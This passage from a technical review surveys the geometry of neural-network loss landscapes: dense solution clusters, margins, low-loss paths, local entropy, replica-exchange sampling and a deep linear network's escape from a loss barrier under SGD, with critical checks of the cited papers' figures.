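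As y grows, the measure concentrates on fewer and fewer reference solutions, until the logarithm of their number, divided by the number of weights, reaches zero. Zecchina and Perrupato call the value of y at this point y*. Above y*, the simplest replica calculation predicts a negative entropy, which is impossible for a system with a finite number of settings. Theorists therefore set y to y* to study the densest regions.

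At y*, by contrast, the local entropy is positive at every small distance for every load below capacity, so clusters of solutions exist even close to capacity. These clusters are exponentially rare compared with the isolated solutions, but they contain exponentially many solutions.

The clusters change shape at a load of about 0.77. Below this load, the number of solutions around a central one rises steadily with distance within the cluster. Above it, the number rises, falls and rises again. The dip is an entropic barrier, which suggests that the large connected region has broken into pieces. In the teacher version, the break-up happens at a load of about 1.1.

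Zecchina and Perrupato describe the conjectures that the densest clusters really break up at this load and that efficient algorithms fail beyond it. If both are right, there are solutions at loads between 0.77 and 0.833 that no efficient algorithm can find. The value 0.77 is less certain than the existence of clusters at low loads, because it comes from the replica-symmetric calculation, which becomes inconsistent above that load.

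A related network gives some direct evidence for the second conjecture. It passes its inputs through a layer of fixed random weights and trains only a second layer of ±1 weights. As the second layer grows, solutions that fit the data appear first, and a large connected cluster of solutions appears only at a greater size. Zecchina and Perrupato show the training error of several algorithms across this range. None fitted the data before the cluster appeared, even at sizes where solutions existed.

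However, dense clusters may not be enough for the simplest algorithms. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) applies the same analysis to a random recurrent network, in which units repeatedly update one another and each unit also feeds back on itself. The solutions here are states that no longer change. Large dense clusters of them appear once the self-feedback reaches about 0.1, and focusing belief propagation can then find them. But the network reaches a stable state when simply left to run only if the feedback is much stronger, about 0.8 according to Zecchina and Perrupato.

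### Margins hold the clusters together

The stability of a pattern measures how far a solution is from misclassifying it, and equals the pattern's label times the neuron's total, divided by √N. The margin of a solution is its lowest stability over all patterns. Flipping one weight changes any stability by at most 2/√N. At a load of 0.5, Baldassi and colleagues find that the largest possible margin is about 0.418. With 2,001 weights, a solution with this margin still classifies every pattern correctly after any nine flips, so there are more than 10²⁴ other solutions exactly nine flips away.

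Baldassi and colleagues used the Franz–Parisi potential to calculate how many solutions surround a typical solution of each margin. At a load of 0.5, typical solutions with zero margin are isolated. Those with a positive margin below about 0.03 sit in a small ball of other solutions, surrounded by a shell that contains none. Between 0.03 and 0.04, the shell contains some solutions, but fewer than the outer part of the ball. Above 0.04, the number of surrounding solutions rises steadily out to a large distance, with no sign of an edge to the region.

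High-margin solutions are far rarer than low-margin ones, but they lie closer together. Each is still isolated from others with the same margin, and a path between two of them must pass through solutions with smaller margins. A dense cluster is thus a collection of high-margin centres whose surroundings overlap.

This gives an easier way to estimate the load at which clusters break up. For maximum-margin solutions, the dip in the count first appears at a load of about 0.73, close to the 0.77 from the reweighted measure. The two need not agree exactly, since a typical maximum-margin solution is not quite the solution with the most neighbours. The solutions that focusing belief propagation found in a perceptron with 2,001 weights had only slightly more neighbours than the theory predicts for maximum-margin solutions, so the algorithm seems to have ended up in the dense region.

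Margins also help explain why ordinary training can find these regions without being designed to. The cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use, keeps falling as confidence in a correct answer grows. Minimising it therefore continues to push margins up after the last error has gone, whereas minimising only the number of errors does not favour larger margins at that point.

### Trainability and low-loss paths

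A solution can have many neighbours and still be a dead end, because the neighbours may themselves be isolated. Barbier (2025), in *Finding the right path*, addressed this by requiring each neighbour to have a close neighbour of its own, and so on along a chain. The resulting collection of chains is the connected ensemble. In the simplest case, its partition function counts every sequence of solutions

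w⁰ → w¹ → w² → … → wᵏ

in which consecutive members have a fixed overlap m very close to 1. At m = 0.9995, each step changes one weight in 4,000. A chain with thousands of steps can end at a solution that has nothing in common with its starting point, without any large jumps along the way.

Barbier first studied chains with no memory, in which each solution is directly correlated only with the ones next to it. In the symmetric perceptron, these chains run through a star-shaped region. Solutions near the ends of a chain lie at the tips of the star, and a path from one tip to another passes through a core of more robust solutions, whose totals stay further from the edges of the band.

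The theory predicts a threshold at which these chains become unstable, and Barbier tested the prediction with a modified Monte Carlo search. The search favoured totals near the middle of the band and flipped one weight at a time. It began with a band wide enough that every weight setting was a solution, then narrowed the band by 0.005 each time the weights were no longer correlated with their starting values. Barbier ran the search five times at each of three loads (0.3, 0.5 and 0.75), with up to 10,000 weights. The runs slowed sharply near the predicted threshold, where the search rejected almost every flip.

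The slowdown also grew with network size, which weakens the comparison with a theory of infinitely large networks. Barbier traced this growth to the steepness of the modified loss near the edges of the band, and it disappeared when the loss was less steep there.

Other kinds of chain are more numerous than chains without memory. Barbier (2026), in *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, allowed correlations between distant members of a chain and found that paths survive to higher loads. At κ = 1, the limit rises from about 0.74 to about 0.98. The table compares these limits with the capacity from the formula above.

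| κ | Paths exist up to load | Solutions exist up to load |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.82 |
| 1.25 | 1.33 | 2.92 |

The calculation therefore finds no connected solutions for roughly the upper half of the loads at which the problem is solvable. As the load approaches the limit, fewer solutions are reachable, and a chain needs more and more steps to get away from its starting point. The solutions along the chain also tolerate more disturbance.

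Barbier's criterion is stricter than the overlap-gap criterion, which requires only that the most robust solutions have other solutions at every distance. These other solutions can exist without a path of small steps leading to them, so the overlap-gap criterion predicts that training stays easy up to higher loads.

Barbier treats the load at which the paths end as the load at which training stops being easy. That is plausible for algorithms that move in small steps, but the simulations tested only the chains without memory. At κ = 1, only theory supports the claim that algorithms can follow the paths between loads of 0.74 and 0.98. Barbier also leaves open whether a different weighting of the chains would reveal more connected regions, so the limits in the table are best read as the highest loads at which this method finds paths.

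### Wide and narrow minima with continuous weights

Most neural networks have continuous weights. A single neuron with such weights has a simple landscape, because each pattern restricts the weights to one side of a flat boundary, and the region that satisfies all the patterns is connected. Separate minima can appear once the network has a second layer. Solutions with continuous weights cannot be counted, so local entropy becomes the logarithm of a volume, and the isolated points become narrow minima.

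Carlo Baldassi, Fabrizio Pittorino and Riccardo Zecchina (2020) studied two-layer networks of this type that learn random patterns. They found a few very wide, flat minima alongside narrower ones, as in the binary case, and the minima of the cross-entropy loss overlapped with the wide ones. Wide and narrow minima commonly coexist, but they also found architectures with no wide minima. Baldassi and colleagues summarise the work on such models similarly, describing many narrow minima, which generalise poorly, and far fewer wide ones, which generalise well.

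Like the dominant states of the p-spin model, the narrow minima can have more total probability because there are exponentially more of them. However, training does not necessarily find them.

### Measuring local entropy in trained networks

All of these calculations assume infinitely large networks and random data. In *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, Bae and Jeong (2026) measured local entropy in small trained networks with two hidden layers. Some had 2,545 weights and classified points in a square, and the others had 2,461 weights and classified small images of handwritten digits. Each network learned 512 examples.

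Bae and Jeong arranged the labels of the points in the square by swapping pairs until the two classes were either thoroughly interwoven or gathered into large patches, always with 256 points in each class. They scored each arrangement by how often a point's nearest neighbours had a different label, on a scale where 1 means random mixing. They made 60 datasets at each of 18 settings and trained ten networks on each dataset, stopping each network once it made no errors.

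Around each trained network, they then estimated

φ(r) = (1/N) ln ⟨exp(−100 L(w))⟩,

where the average runs over all directions at distance r from the trained weights. A distance of 1 means that the weights have changed by 1 on average (in the root-mean-square sense). L is the average training loss plus a small penalty on large weights. Because L is an average over 512 examples, the inverse temperature of 100 corresponds to β ≈ 0.2 in the Bayesian convention, so the measurement is hotter than the ordinary posterior distribution.

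Bae and Jeong used sequential Monte Carlo because so few directions keep the loss low that choosing them at random would fail. The method starts with 512 directions and no preference for low loss, then strengthens that preference in small steps. After each step, it records how much the average weight of the directions has fallen. When a few directions come to dominate, it copies the good ones, drops the poor ones, and moves every direction slightly so that the copies spread out. Multiplying the recorded changes gives the average in the formula. Each measurement combined two independent runs.

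They checked the method on a perceptron with continuous weights and Gaussian random patterns, for which a replica calculation gives the exact curve in the limit of large networks. As the perceptron grew from 40 to 320 weights, the estimates approached that curve. This is a good sign, but the test was easier than the real task because it used at most 320 weights, a load of only 0.1 and 32,768 directions per measurement, whereas the trained networks had about 2,500 weights and were measured with 1,024 directions.

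The low-loss volume shrank faster near the trained weights when the labels were more interwoven. Farther out, it shrank slowly and at nearly the same rate for all the datasets, so the earlier difference between them remained. At a distance of 1, the low-loss settings classified about 93 per cent of the training points correctly for the simplest datasets, but only 60 per cent for the most interwoven.

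The digit images gave a similar result. The low-loss volume shrank sooner around networks that had learned to tell 4 from 9 than around networks that had learned the easier task of telling 0 from 1. In another test, the networks had to tell odd digits from even ones while Bae and Jeong flipped a growing share of the labels at random. The more labels they flipped, the more sharply the volume shrank close to the solution. With the most label noise, the volume grew again over a middle range of distances, which did not happen with any of the twelve digit pairs they tested with true labels.

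That last result is a reason for caution in generalizing from the perceptron, whose labels are also random. Bae and Jeong suggest that random labels may create a special geometry, and that theories based on such labels may not describe networks trained on natural data.

### Why one flatness number is not enough

Researchers often summarise a minimum by a single measure of flatness, usually its curvature. In a bowl with fixed curvature, the outward slope of the loss in any direction grows in proportion to distance from the minimum, so slope divided by distance is constant in that direction. The low-loss average puts more weight on flatter directions as distance grows, so the average of slope divided by distance can stay level or fall, but not rise.

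In the trained networks it first rose and then fell. The walls became steeper some way out from the solution, in a manner that no measurement of curvature at the centre could have predicted. (The networks had stopped at their first error-free point, which need not be an exact minimum. Bae and Jeong repeated the comparison between clean and random labels in a way that cancels any leftover tilt, and the difference remained.)

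Measuring farther out would mislead for a different reason, because the slopes there are nearly the same for simple and complex datasets even though the remaining volumes are very different. The ranking of two solutions can also change with distance, since the one that is flatter at the centre may have a steep wall closer to it. A useful description must give the low-loss volume over the whole range of distances that a disturbance might cover.

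### Dense regions and new data

Local entropy measures how well a solution tolerates changes to its weights, but that tolerance may not extend to new training data. For example, a binary perceptron with 2,001 weights might have a solution with a margin of 0.418, deep inside a dense cluster. If further training reverses the label of one stored pattern whose stability is right at the margin, no solution in the cluster fits the new label, however many solutions there are, because they all give the pattern its old label.

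Flipping ten weights is enough to reverse the neuron's answer if all ten currently support it. Ten flips chosen at random would reverse it only about once in a thousand attempts. Because training on new data makes directed changes rather than random ones, it can break a solution that would usually survive the same number of random flips.

Density can help when the new data do not conflict with the old. If the neuron has to learn an additional random pattern while still training on the original ones, a solution in a dense cluster will often have another solution nearby that fits all the patterns. From an isolated solution, the neuron would have to change a large fraction of its weights. But fine-tuning often leaves out the original data, and then nothing in the loss keeps the weights inside the cluster. Bae and Jeong did not train their networks further on changed data, so their measurements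 do not show whether the solutions with more low-loss volume around them would have kept their original answers longer.

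## Small networks: heat capacity and replica exchange

Most of what is known about the binary perceptron comes from calculations for infinitely large networks. A real network with a few dozen weights is small enough to map directly, by listing the minima of its loss and the saddle points between them. Chemists developed tools for this kind of mapping to study how clusters of atoms change shape, and some of those chemists have applied the same programs to neural networks.

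### Disconnectivity graphs

A disconnectivity graph is a tree that shows which minima are connected and how high the barriers between them are. Each branch ends at the loss of one minimum, and two branches join at the lowest loss that allows passage between their minima. To draw the graph, a researcher collects minima by repeatedly perturbing the weights and minimizing the loss again. The researcher then finds the transition states, which are points of zero gradient where the loss curves downward along exactly one direction. Following the steepest path down from each side of a transition state shows which two minima it connects. Finally, for each of a series of loss levels, the researcher groups together all the minima connected by paths that stay at or below that level.

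*The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (Mehta, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) did this for networks that learn XOR, a function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There were only four training examples, and the loss included a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. The number of minima grew quickly with the number of hidden units and shrank as λ increased. With six hidden units and λ = 0.01, only two useful minima remained, and in one of them three of the six units had no connections left.

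Raising λ removes a minimum by moving it toward a transition state until the two meet and vanish. In this small example, changing the loss function removes a barrier, as fine-tuning might. Mehta and colleagues also tested their trained networks on inputs between and around the four training points. The networks with fewer connections generally produced more sensible outputs there, even though nearly all the minima fitted the training data.

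The number of minima grows quickly with the number of hidden units. In *Perspective*, Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017) trained networks to predict which of four stable shapes a three-atom cluster would relax into, given the starting distances between the atoms. They found 162 minima with three hidden units and 19,045 with six. In a network of about 8,000 weights that classified handwritten digits, they found 142 minima with similar losses and error rates between 13.3 and 16.2 per cent on new images. But the minima fell into groups that got different images wrong. A network could therefore move to another minimum with a similar loss and misclassify images it had previously got right.

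Minima on the same part of the tree can also share particular weights. Niroomand and Wales (2023), in *Physics-Inspired Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, studied a small network that detects credit-card fraud. In the group containing the lowest minimum, three weights, all from one input, had almost the same values at every minimum. The best network in the group had a 95 per cent chance of ranking a random fraudulent payment above a random honest one. Scrambling the three shared weights reduced this to 76 per cent, while equally large changes to three random weights reduced it to about 90 per cent. The shared weights evidently matter to the solution, but this test does not show whether further training would change them.

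A disconnectivity graph shows the height of each pass but not its width or the size of the basins. Two minima that join at a low loss may still be separated by an entropic barrier.

### Counting the weight settings at each loss

The density of states, g(L), measures how much of weight space has a loss close to L. Its logarithm is the entropy at that loss. At inverse temperature β, the probability of finding loss L is proportional to g(L) exp(−βL), so g(L) determines the distribution of the loss at every temperature.

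Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, counted the weight settings at each loss level for XOR networks with between one and 18 hidden units. They drew weights at random, then checked the results with Wang–Landau sampling, which is designed to visit all loss levels about equally often. The loss was the squared error averaged over the four examples. The entropy peaked at losses of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with far fewer settings in between. These losses correspond to getting zero, one, two, three or four examples completely wrong. The peak at 0.5 was the highest, and there are six ways to choose two wrong examples out of four.

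With one hidden unit, no settings gave zero loss. Such a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through functions that only rise or only fall, so it can separate the examples only by a single cut-off on the total. If the input weights are a and b, the totals for the four examples are 0, a, b and a + b, each plus the same constant. XOR requires a and b to give one answer and 0 and a + b to give the other. Both pairs have the same average, so no cut-off can separate them.

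A network with two hidden units has nine weights and can solve the problem. Its entropy curve had small extra peaks between the main ones, which Yang and colleagues attribute to plateaus in the landscape. The scarcity of weight settings between peaks acts as an entropic barrier. The extra peaks faded as they added hidden units, which they explain by the added dimensions providing ways around the smaller network's narrow passages. But they saw no clear benefit in training at this size. The network with 18 hidden units converged faster than the one with two only in the final stage, when both losses were already falling steadily.

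The count also combines weight settings that have the same loss for different reasons. Early in training, the two-unit network stayed near a loss of 0.25 for about 70,000 passes through the data, with all its outputs close to 0.5 and each example contributing an error of about 0.25. A network that gets three examples right and one completely wrong has the same loss. A dip in the entropy curve therefore shows that intermediate losses are rare across weight space, but it does not show where a particular training run meets a barrier.

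### Heat capacity

The heat capacity is the rate at which the average energy rises with temperature. For a Gibbs distribution it can be calculated from the fluctuations at a single temperature:

C = d⟨E⟩/dT = (⟨E²⟩ − ⟨E⟩²) / T².

A basin with curvature in d directions has an average energy of dT/2 above its bottom, so its contribution to the heat capacity is a constant d/2. A peak above this constant usually means that probability is moving between basins with different energies as the temperature changes.

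In the two-basin example from the first section, ten directions give a background of 5. If p is the probability of the wide basin, switching between the basins adds

p(1 − p) × (0.2303/T)².

At T = 0.01 the basins are equally probable, so this term is 23.03²/4, or about 133. It falls to about 43 when the temperature is 10 per cent higher or lower, and at T = 0.02 it is negligible. The peak marks the temperature at which the favoured basin changes, and its height depends on the difference in entropy. However, the calculation assumes that the weights visit both basins in the right proportions. A simulation that stays in one basin would give a heat capacity of 5 at every temperature.

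Ballard and colleagues avoided this sampling problem by working from their list of minima. They treated each minimum as a quadratic bowl, added up their partition functions, and calculated the heat capacity from the total. For the three-atom task with three hidden units, the heat capacity had peaks at temperatures near 0.2, 9 and 20. They then repeated the calculation with only the lowest minima to see which ones produced each peak. The lowest two were enough to produce the peak at 0.2, and the lowest 124 were enough for the one at 9. The largest peak appeared only after they included a minimum with one exceptionally flat direction. They acknowledge that the quadratic approximation breaks down for that minimum.

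The approximation is doubtful for the other peaks too. This network has 28 weights, and one combination has no effect on the loss. At T = 0.2, the remaining 27 directions would raise the average loss by 2.7 above the bottom of each bowl. Setting every weight to zero gives all four shapes equal probability, at a loss of only ln 4, or about 1.4, so weights at this temperature would probably not stay inside the bowls. The peaks show that the minima differ greatly in curvature, but they are weak evidence that the real network switches between solutions at those temperatures.

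### How replica exchange works

For networks with thousands of weights, listing the minima is impractical, and researchers have to sample the Gibbs distribution instead. At low temperature, a sampler can spend its entire run in one basin. Replica exchange, also called parallel tempering, runs copies of the network at several temperatures and lets them trade places:

1. Choose a series of temperatures, usually separated by a constant factor, and start one copy of the network at each.
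2. Run each copy at its own temperature for a fixed number of steps.
3. Pick two copies at neighbouring temperatures, with inverse temperatures β₁ and β₂ and energies E₁ and E₂.
4. Swap their weights with probability min(1, exp[(β₁−β₂)(E₁−E₂)]).
5. Return to step 2, recording the weights found at each temperature.

The rule in step 4 compares the joint probability of the two copies before and after the swap. It leaves the Gibbs distribution at each temperature unchanged, so the cold samples remain valid even though some came from hotter runs.

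Suppose that, in the two-basin landscape, a copy at T = 0.010 is in the narrow basin with a typical energy of 0.050, and a copy at T = 0.011 is in the wide basin with a typical energy of 0.285. The inverse temperatures are 100 and 90.9, so the exponent is 9.1 × (−0.235), or about −2.1, and the swap succeeds with probability 0.12. If the hotter copy were instead at T = 0.020, its typical energy would be 0.330 and the exponent would be −14, giving the swap less than a one-in-a-million chance of success. A swap that moves the lower-energy copy to the colder temperature always succeeds.

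The heat capacity C determines how closely the temperatures must be spaced. The average energy differs by about CΔT between neighbours separated by ΔT, so the exponent in the swap acceptance probability is typically about −C(ΔT/T)². Swaps are common only if ΔT/T is at most about 1/√C. Since C usually grows in proportion to the number of weights, the number of temperatures needed grows roughly as the square root of the number of weights. The spacing must be even closer near a peak in C.

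### Bayesian networks at different temperatures

Baldock and Marzari (2019), in *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature*, used replica exchange on networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had 256 inputs, three hidden layers of 40 units and ten outputs, for a total of 13,970 weights. (The paper gives 10,690, which is the total for a network with one hidden layer.) They raised the Bayesian likelihood to the power 1/T, so T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior and higher temperatures reduce the influence of the data. The main experiment used 112 temperatures from 0.01 to 100.

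Each copy moved by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the weights a random momentum, simulates their motion across the landscape for a while, and accepts or rejects their final position according to the change in total energy. The copies made ten such moves between rounds of swaps.

At low temperatures the usual network fitted the training images almost perfectly, but its loss on new images was lowest near T = 1 with 50 or 500 training images, and somewhat above T = 1 with 5,000. At all three training set sizes, sampling at T = 1 gave much better predictions than ordinary training. A second network, whose outputs could not express confident predictions, had its lowest loss on new images at temperatures far below 1.

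The best temperature thus depends on the network and the data. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes how Bayesian networks often predict better below T = 1, which may mean that the prior or the likelihood is badly chosen. A temperature that gives good predictions therefore provides some information about the fit of the statistical model, but does not identify solutions that would last under further training.

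Baldock and Marzari also found that training accuracy declined gradually as the temperature rose. Yallup (2026), in *Quenched Ensemble Sampling*, looked for an abrupt transition in another way, using networks of 528 to 1,280 weights on five small classification tasks. At such a transition, the distribution of the loss has two peaks, one for each competing state. Yallup found no such double peak at T = 1.

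Both results suggest that small networks often go smoothly from fitting the data to not fitting them. The results do not rule out separate basins with similar losses, because moving between such basins would not show up in the average loss. The free energy of the p-spin model likewise shows no sign of the dynamic transition.

### Checking whether the sampler has worked

The simplest check is the share of attempted swaps that succeed between each pair of neighbouring temperatures. *Non-reversible Parallel Tempering for Deep Posterior Approximation* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a common recommendation of 20 to 40 per cent when the number of copies is limited. A low rate between two neighbours means their energies rarely overlap. The temperatures may be too far apart, or there may be a peak in the heat capacity between them. A high rate can be misleading, since the same two copies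 may keep swapping back and forth, or every copy may be in the same wrong basin.

Yallup's tests show that a sampler can completely miss a basin while its statistics look good. The target distribution had a broad region with 10 per cent of the probability and a narrow spike with the other 90 per cent. Yallup moved 1,000 samples through a series of falling temperatures, and they all stayed in the broad region. The estimate of ln Z was too low by 2.3, or ln 10, as expected when nine-tenths of the probability is missed. Yet the effective sample size, which estimates the equivalent number of independent samples, was higher than for the method that found the spike. In ten dimensions it was about 48,000 per million gradient evaluations, compared with 6,600.

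That test ran one temperature after another, without swaps, but replica exchange can fail in the same way if every copy starts in the broad region. At high temperature the spike holds almost no probability, so a hot copy is unlikely to find it. The method that succeeded lowers a ceiling on the loss instead of the temperature, which keeps the samples moving toward lower loss through the gap.

A round trip is the journey of one copy from the coldest temperature to the hottest and back. It is a stricter test than the swap rate, because a copy must cross every step. For one common way of scheduling swaps, Deng and colleagues estimate the average time for P copies as

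2P + 2P × Σ r/(1 − r)

rounds, where r is the share of swaps that fail at each step. With ten copies and a failure rate of 70 per cent, a round trip takes 440 rounds. With a failure rate of 99.5 per cent, it takes about 36,000. Slow trips point to a bottleneck at one or more steps. But fast trips are no use if the hottest temperature is too low for a copy to leave its basin, since it then returns to the cold end with much the same solution.

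Heating and cooling the network without swaps gives another test of equilibrium. If the average loss at a given temperature depends on whether the network is being heated or cooled, which is called hysteresis, at least one run is out of equilibrium. In the two-basin landscape, a fast cooling run that starts in the wide basin will still be there at T = 0.008, with an average loss of 0.27. A heating run that starts in the narrow basin will have an average loss of 0.04 at the same temperature. This gap is not enough to identify the kind of barrier, because slow movement through a narrow passage would also produce a gap. Runs can also be out of equilibrium without hysteresis if both stay in the same metastable basin or move between basins with the same loss.

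Independent chains that start in different places should eventually sample the same region. Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, tested this in a two-layer network with 1,000 trainable weights and random labels. They gave it 1,800 examples, close to the most that ordinary gradient descent could fit. At T = 0.018, the overlap was close to 1 between weights from the same chain but only about 0.63 between weights from different chains, so each chain had stayed near its starting point. At T = 18, both overlaps were about 0.6, so the chains were moving freely, but the network had begun to make mistakes on its training data.

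Zambon and colleagues also ran pairs of copies with a restraint that opposed any increase in the distance between them and otherwise let them move freely. The copies met without climbing any significant barrier or making a training error. Their winding paths led through a narrow central region, while a straight line between the same solutions would have crossed much higher losses. Cold chains that disagree have therefore not mixed, but the reason may be that the connecting paths are hard to find rather than that high barriers separate the chains.

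With only 200 examples, the chains agreed at every temperature Zambon and colleagues tried, including the lowest. But agreement is reassuring only if the starting points were varied enough, because chains that all begin in one metastable basin will also agree. Chains can also appear to disagree only because their hidden units are in a different order. Zambon and colleagues avoided this by using a network in which each hidden unit has its own inputs.

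### Why large networks are harder

Replica exchange requires a full copy of the network for every temperature, and an exact swap requires the loss over the whole training set. In *Surrogate-assisted parallel tempering for Bayesian neural learning*, Chandra, Jain and colleagues (2018) trained a second model to estimate the likelihood for some of the proposed weights. This saves time, but errors in the estimates can change which weights the sampler accepts.

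Estimating the loss from a small batch of examples causes a more serious problem. Suppose a sampler uses 500 images to estimate the total loss on 50,000, and the difference in loss between two copies has a standard deviation of 0.1 across images. The estimated total difference then has a standard error of about 224. If the inverse temperatures differ by 0.1, the exponent in the swap rule has a standard error of about 22. Because the exponential magnifies upward errors more than downward ones, the average result is too high by a factor of about exp(250). Correcting this bias requires subtracting about 250 from the exponent, after which almost no swaps succeed.

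Deng and colleagues estimate that replica exchange with such corrections would need thousands of copies for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They instead used ten copies and gave up exactness. Each copy trained by SGD with a different learning rate, which served as its temperature. Two neighbouring copies swapped when the hotter one's batch loss was lower by at least a certain margin, and the algorithm adjusted this margin until 0.5 per cent of attempted swaps succeeded. Compared with training ten copies without swaps, this raised accuracy from 76.6 to 77.4 per cent for a 20-layer network and from 81.5 to 82.0 per cent for a 56-layer network.

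In *Training Deep Neural Networks by optimizing over nonlocal paths in hyperparameter space*, Pushkarov, Maksymenko and colleagues (2019) had already exchanged learning rates between copies in this way. They also used dropout, which switches off random units during training, and found that more dropout made the weights wander farther, as a higher temperature would. Such methods can improve training, but the copies do not follow Gibbs distributions at known temperatures, so their swap rates and round trips cannot show which solutions have the lowest free energy.

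In 2025 and 2026, Zambon and colleagues and Yallup sampled networks with at most 1,280 weights. *Position* (2026), a paper on sampling for Bayesian deep learning, argues that the main difficulty at larger scales is exploring the landscape, and that better samplers alone will not solve it. It recommends running many chains in parallel, starting from networks found by ordinary training. This reduces the computation needed for good predictions. However, if the chains never cross between basins, the share of samples in each basin reflects where training put the chains and does not measure how probable or stable that basin is.

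## A deep linear network trapped behind a loss barrier

In a small enough network, researchers can measure a basin's lifetime directly by putting the network in the basin, continuing to train it and seeing how long it stays there. Ersoy and Wiesner did this with a deep linear network in June 2026. The layers of such a network are matrices that multiply together into a single matrix, but the network's loss landscape can still have several minima because the loss depends on the product of the layers.

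The network had three layers of weights, with two inputs, two outputs and ten units in each hidden layer. Ersoy and Wiesner count 170 weights, but these sizes give 140, or 162 with biases. The data contained two features, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. Each feature is a combination of inputs that predicts a combination of outputs.

### Why an unlearned feature can stay unlearned

Training minimised the squared error plus a penalty on the squares of the weights, a standard technique called L2 regularisation. If η is the strength of a feature in the data, s the strength the network has learned and μ the strength of the penalty, Ersoy and Wiesner give the loss for each feature as

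½(s − η)² + (μ/2)s^(2/3).

The power of 2/3 comes from the three layers. If each layer contributes a weight a, the learned strength is s = a³, while the penalty depends on a², which equals s^(2/3).

For small a, learning the feature reduces the error by about ηa³ but adds (μ/2)a² to the penalty. Since a³ shrinks faster than a² as a approaches 0, the first steps raise the loss. With η = 0.8 and μ = 0.32, a weight of 0.1 per layer reduces the error by 0.0008 but adds 0.0016 to the penalty. At 0.5 per layer, the error falls by 0.092 and the penalty is only 0.04. By this formula, fully learning the feature lowers the loss from 0.320 to 0.131, but a network that starts at s = 0 and only moves downhill will never learn it.

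This trap requires at least three layers. With two, the reduction in error and the penalty both grow as a², so whichever is larger at the start stays larger until the feature is partly learned. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved that the best solution for two layers changes continuously as the penalty strength varies, whereas in deeper networks it jumps. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, extended the analysis to networks with several outputs and found a separate transition for each feature, with the weakest feature disappearing first as the penalty strength rises.

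The jump produces hysteresis. As μ rises, the network keeps a feature until its minimum disappears. When μ falls again, s = 0 is still a local minimum, so training without noise does not bring the feature back.

Similar jumps occur in nonlinear networks. In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) gradually raised the penalty on a classifier of handwritten digits and saw five main transitions. At each one, the network lost the ability to recognise particular digits. Three networks that started from different solutions followed the same curve. But the linear theory has limits here. Ladewig and colleagues examined the weights from these experiments and found that no new features appeared suddenly at penalties below about 0.02.

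### The escape experiment

To trap the network, Ersoy and Wiesner first trained it with a penalty strong enough to remove the weaker feature (μ = 0.361) or both features (μ = 0.43). They then lowered the penalty to 0.32 and continued training with ordinary SGD, using a learning rate of 0.08 and batches of 64 from a training set of 512 examples. They repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds.

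| Starting point | Time to learn both features |
|---|---|
| Random weights | About 10 epochs |
| Weaker feature missing | About 5,500 epochs |
| Both features missing | More than 10,000 epochs |

The networks with both features missing spent more than 7,000 epochs (passes through the training data) learning the first one, then stalled again before learning the second. In general, the obstacles that take longest to cross account for most of the total time. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, proved upper and lower bounds on the time SGD takes to reach a global minimum. The hardest set of obstacles on the way determines both bounds.

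Ersoy and Wiesner then measured the escape time at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005. If the effective temperature is proportional to learning rate divided by batch size, the Arrhenius law predicts that the logarithm of the escape time rises linearly with batch size divided by learning rate. A straight line fitted the results with R² = 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit.

This evidence is good but less decisive than it looks. A smaller learning rate slows all movement, so even a network with no barrier to cross would take ten times as long at 0.0005 as at 0.005. For these five learning rates, that slowdown alone would give an R² of 0.91. The better fit favours a real barrier, but the batch size stayed at 64 throughout, so the experiment did not test the predicted dependence on batch size.

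In another run, Ersoy and Wiesner trained on only 25 examples with μ = 0.0025. The test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply, as in grokking. They propose that escape over a barrier explains grokking, though other researchers dispute this kind of explanation. But the batch size was again 64, larger than the training set. Unless the batches repeated examples, every batch contained all the data and there was no sampling noise to drive an escape.

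Slow growth from small weights could produce the same plateau. With a penalty on all three layers and η = 0.8, a leftover weight of 0.01 per layer is already past the barrier. At the learning rate of 0.1 used in this run, plain gradient descent would take about 1,500 steps to grow the weights to full size.

### How high was the barrier?

The preprint gives inconsistent values for the barrier. Its main loss formula penalizes the weights of only one layer, but its condition for finding minima and saddles penalizes those of all three, so the two penalties differ by a factor of three. Ladewig and colleagues use the three-layer version, ½(s − η)² + (3μ/2)s^(2/3).

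The table compares the two versions for the weaker feature. It also includes μ = 0.03 because one figure caption gives that value for the trapping experiment, while the text gives 0.32.

| | As printed, μ = 0.32 | Three-layer penalty, μ = 0.32 | Three-layer penalty, μ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned strength at the minimum | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Strength at the saddle | 0.0024 | 0.093 | 0.00005 |
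| Loss with the feature unlearned | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Loss with the feature learned | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.038 |
| Barrier to learning | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.00002 |
| Barrier to forgetting | 0.19 | 0.009 | 0.28 |

Ersoy and Wiesner report a saddle at 0.41 and a barrier of 0.003, which match none of these columns. This feature cannot have a saddle at 0.41 at any penalty. As the penalty rises, the saddle and the minimum move toward each other and meet at η/4, or 0.2, so the saddle is always below 0.2.

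The paper's measurements point to the three-layer version, which predicts that the two features should disappear at penalties of 0.351 and 0.411, close to the observed 0.36 and 0.42. Under the printed loss, they would disappear at 1.05 and 1.23.

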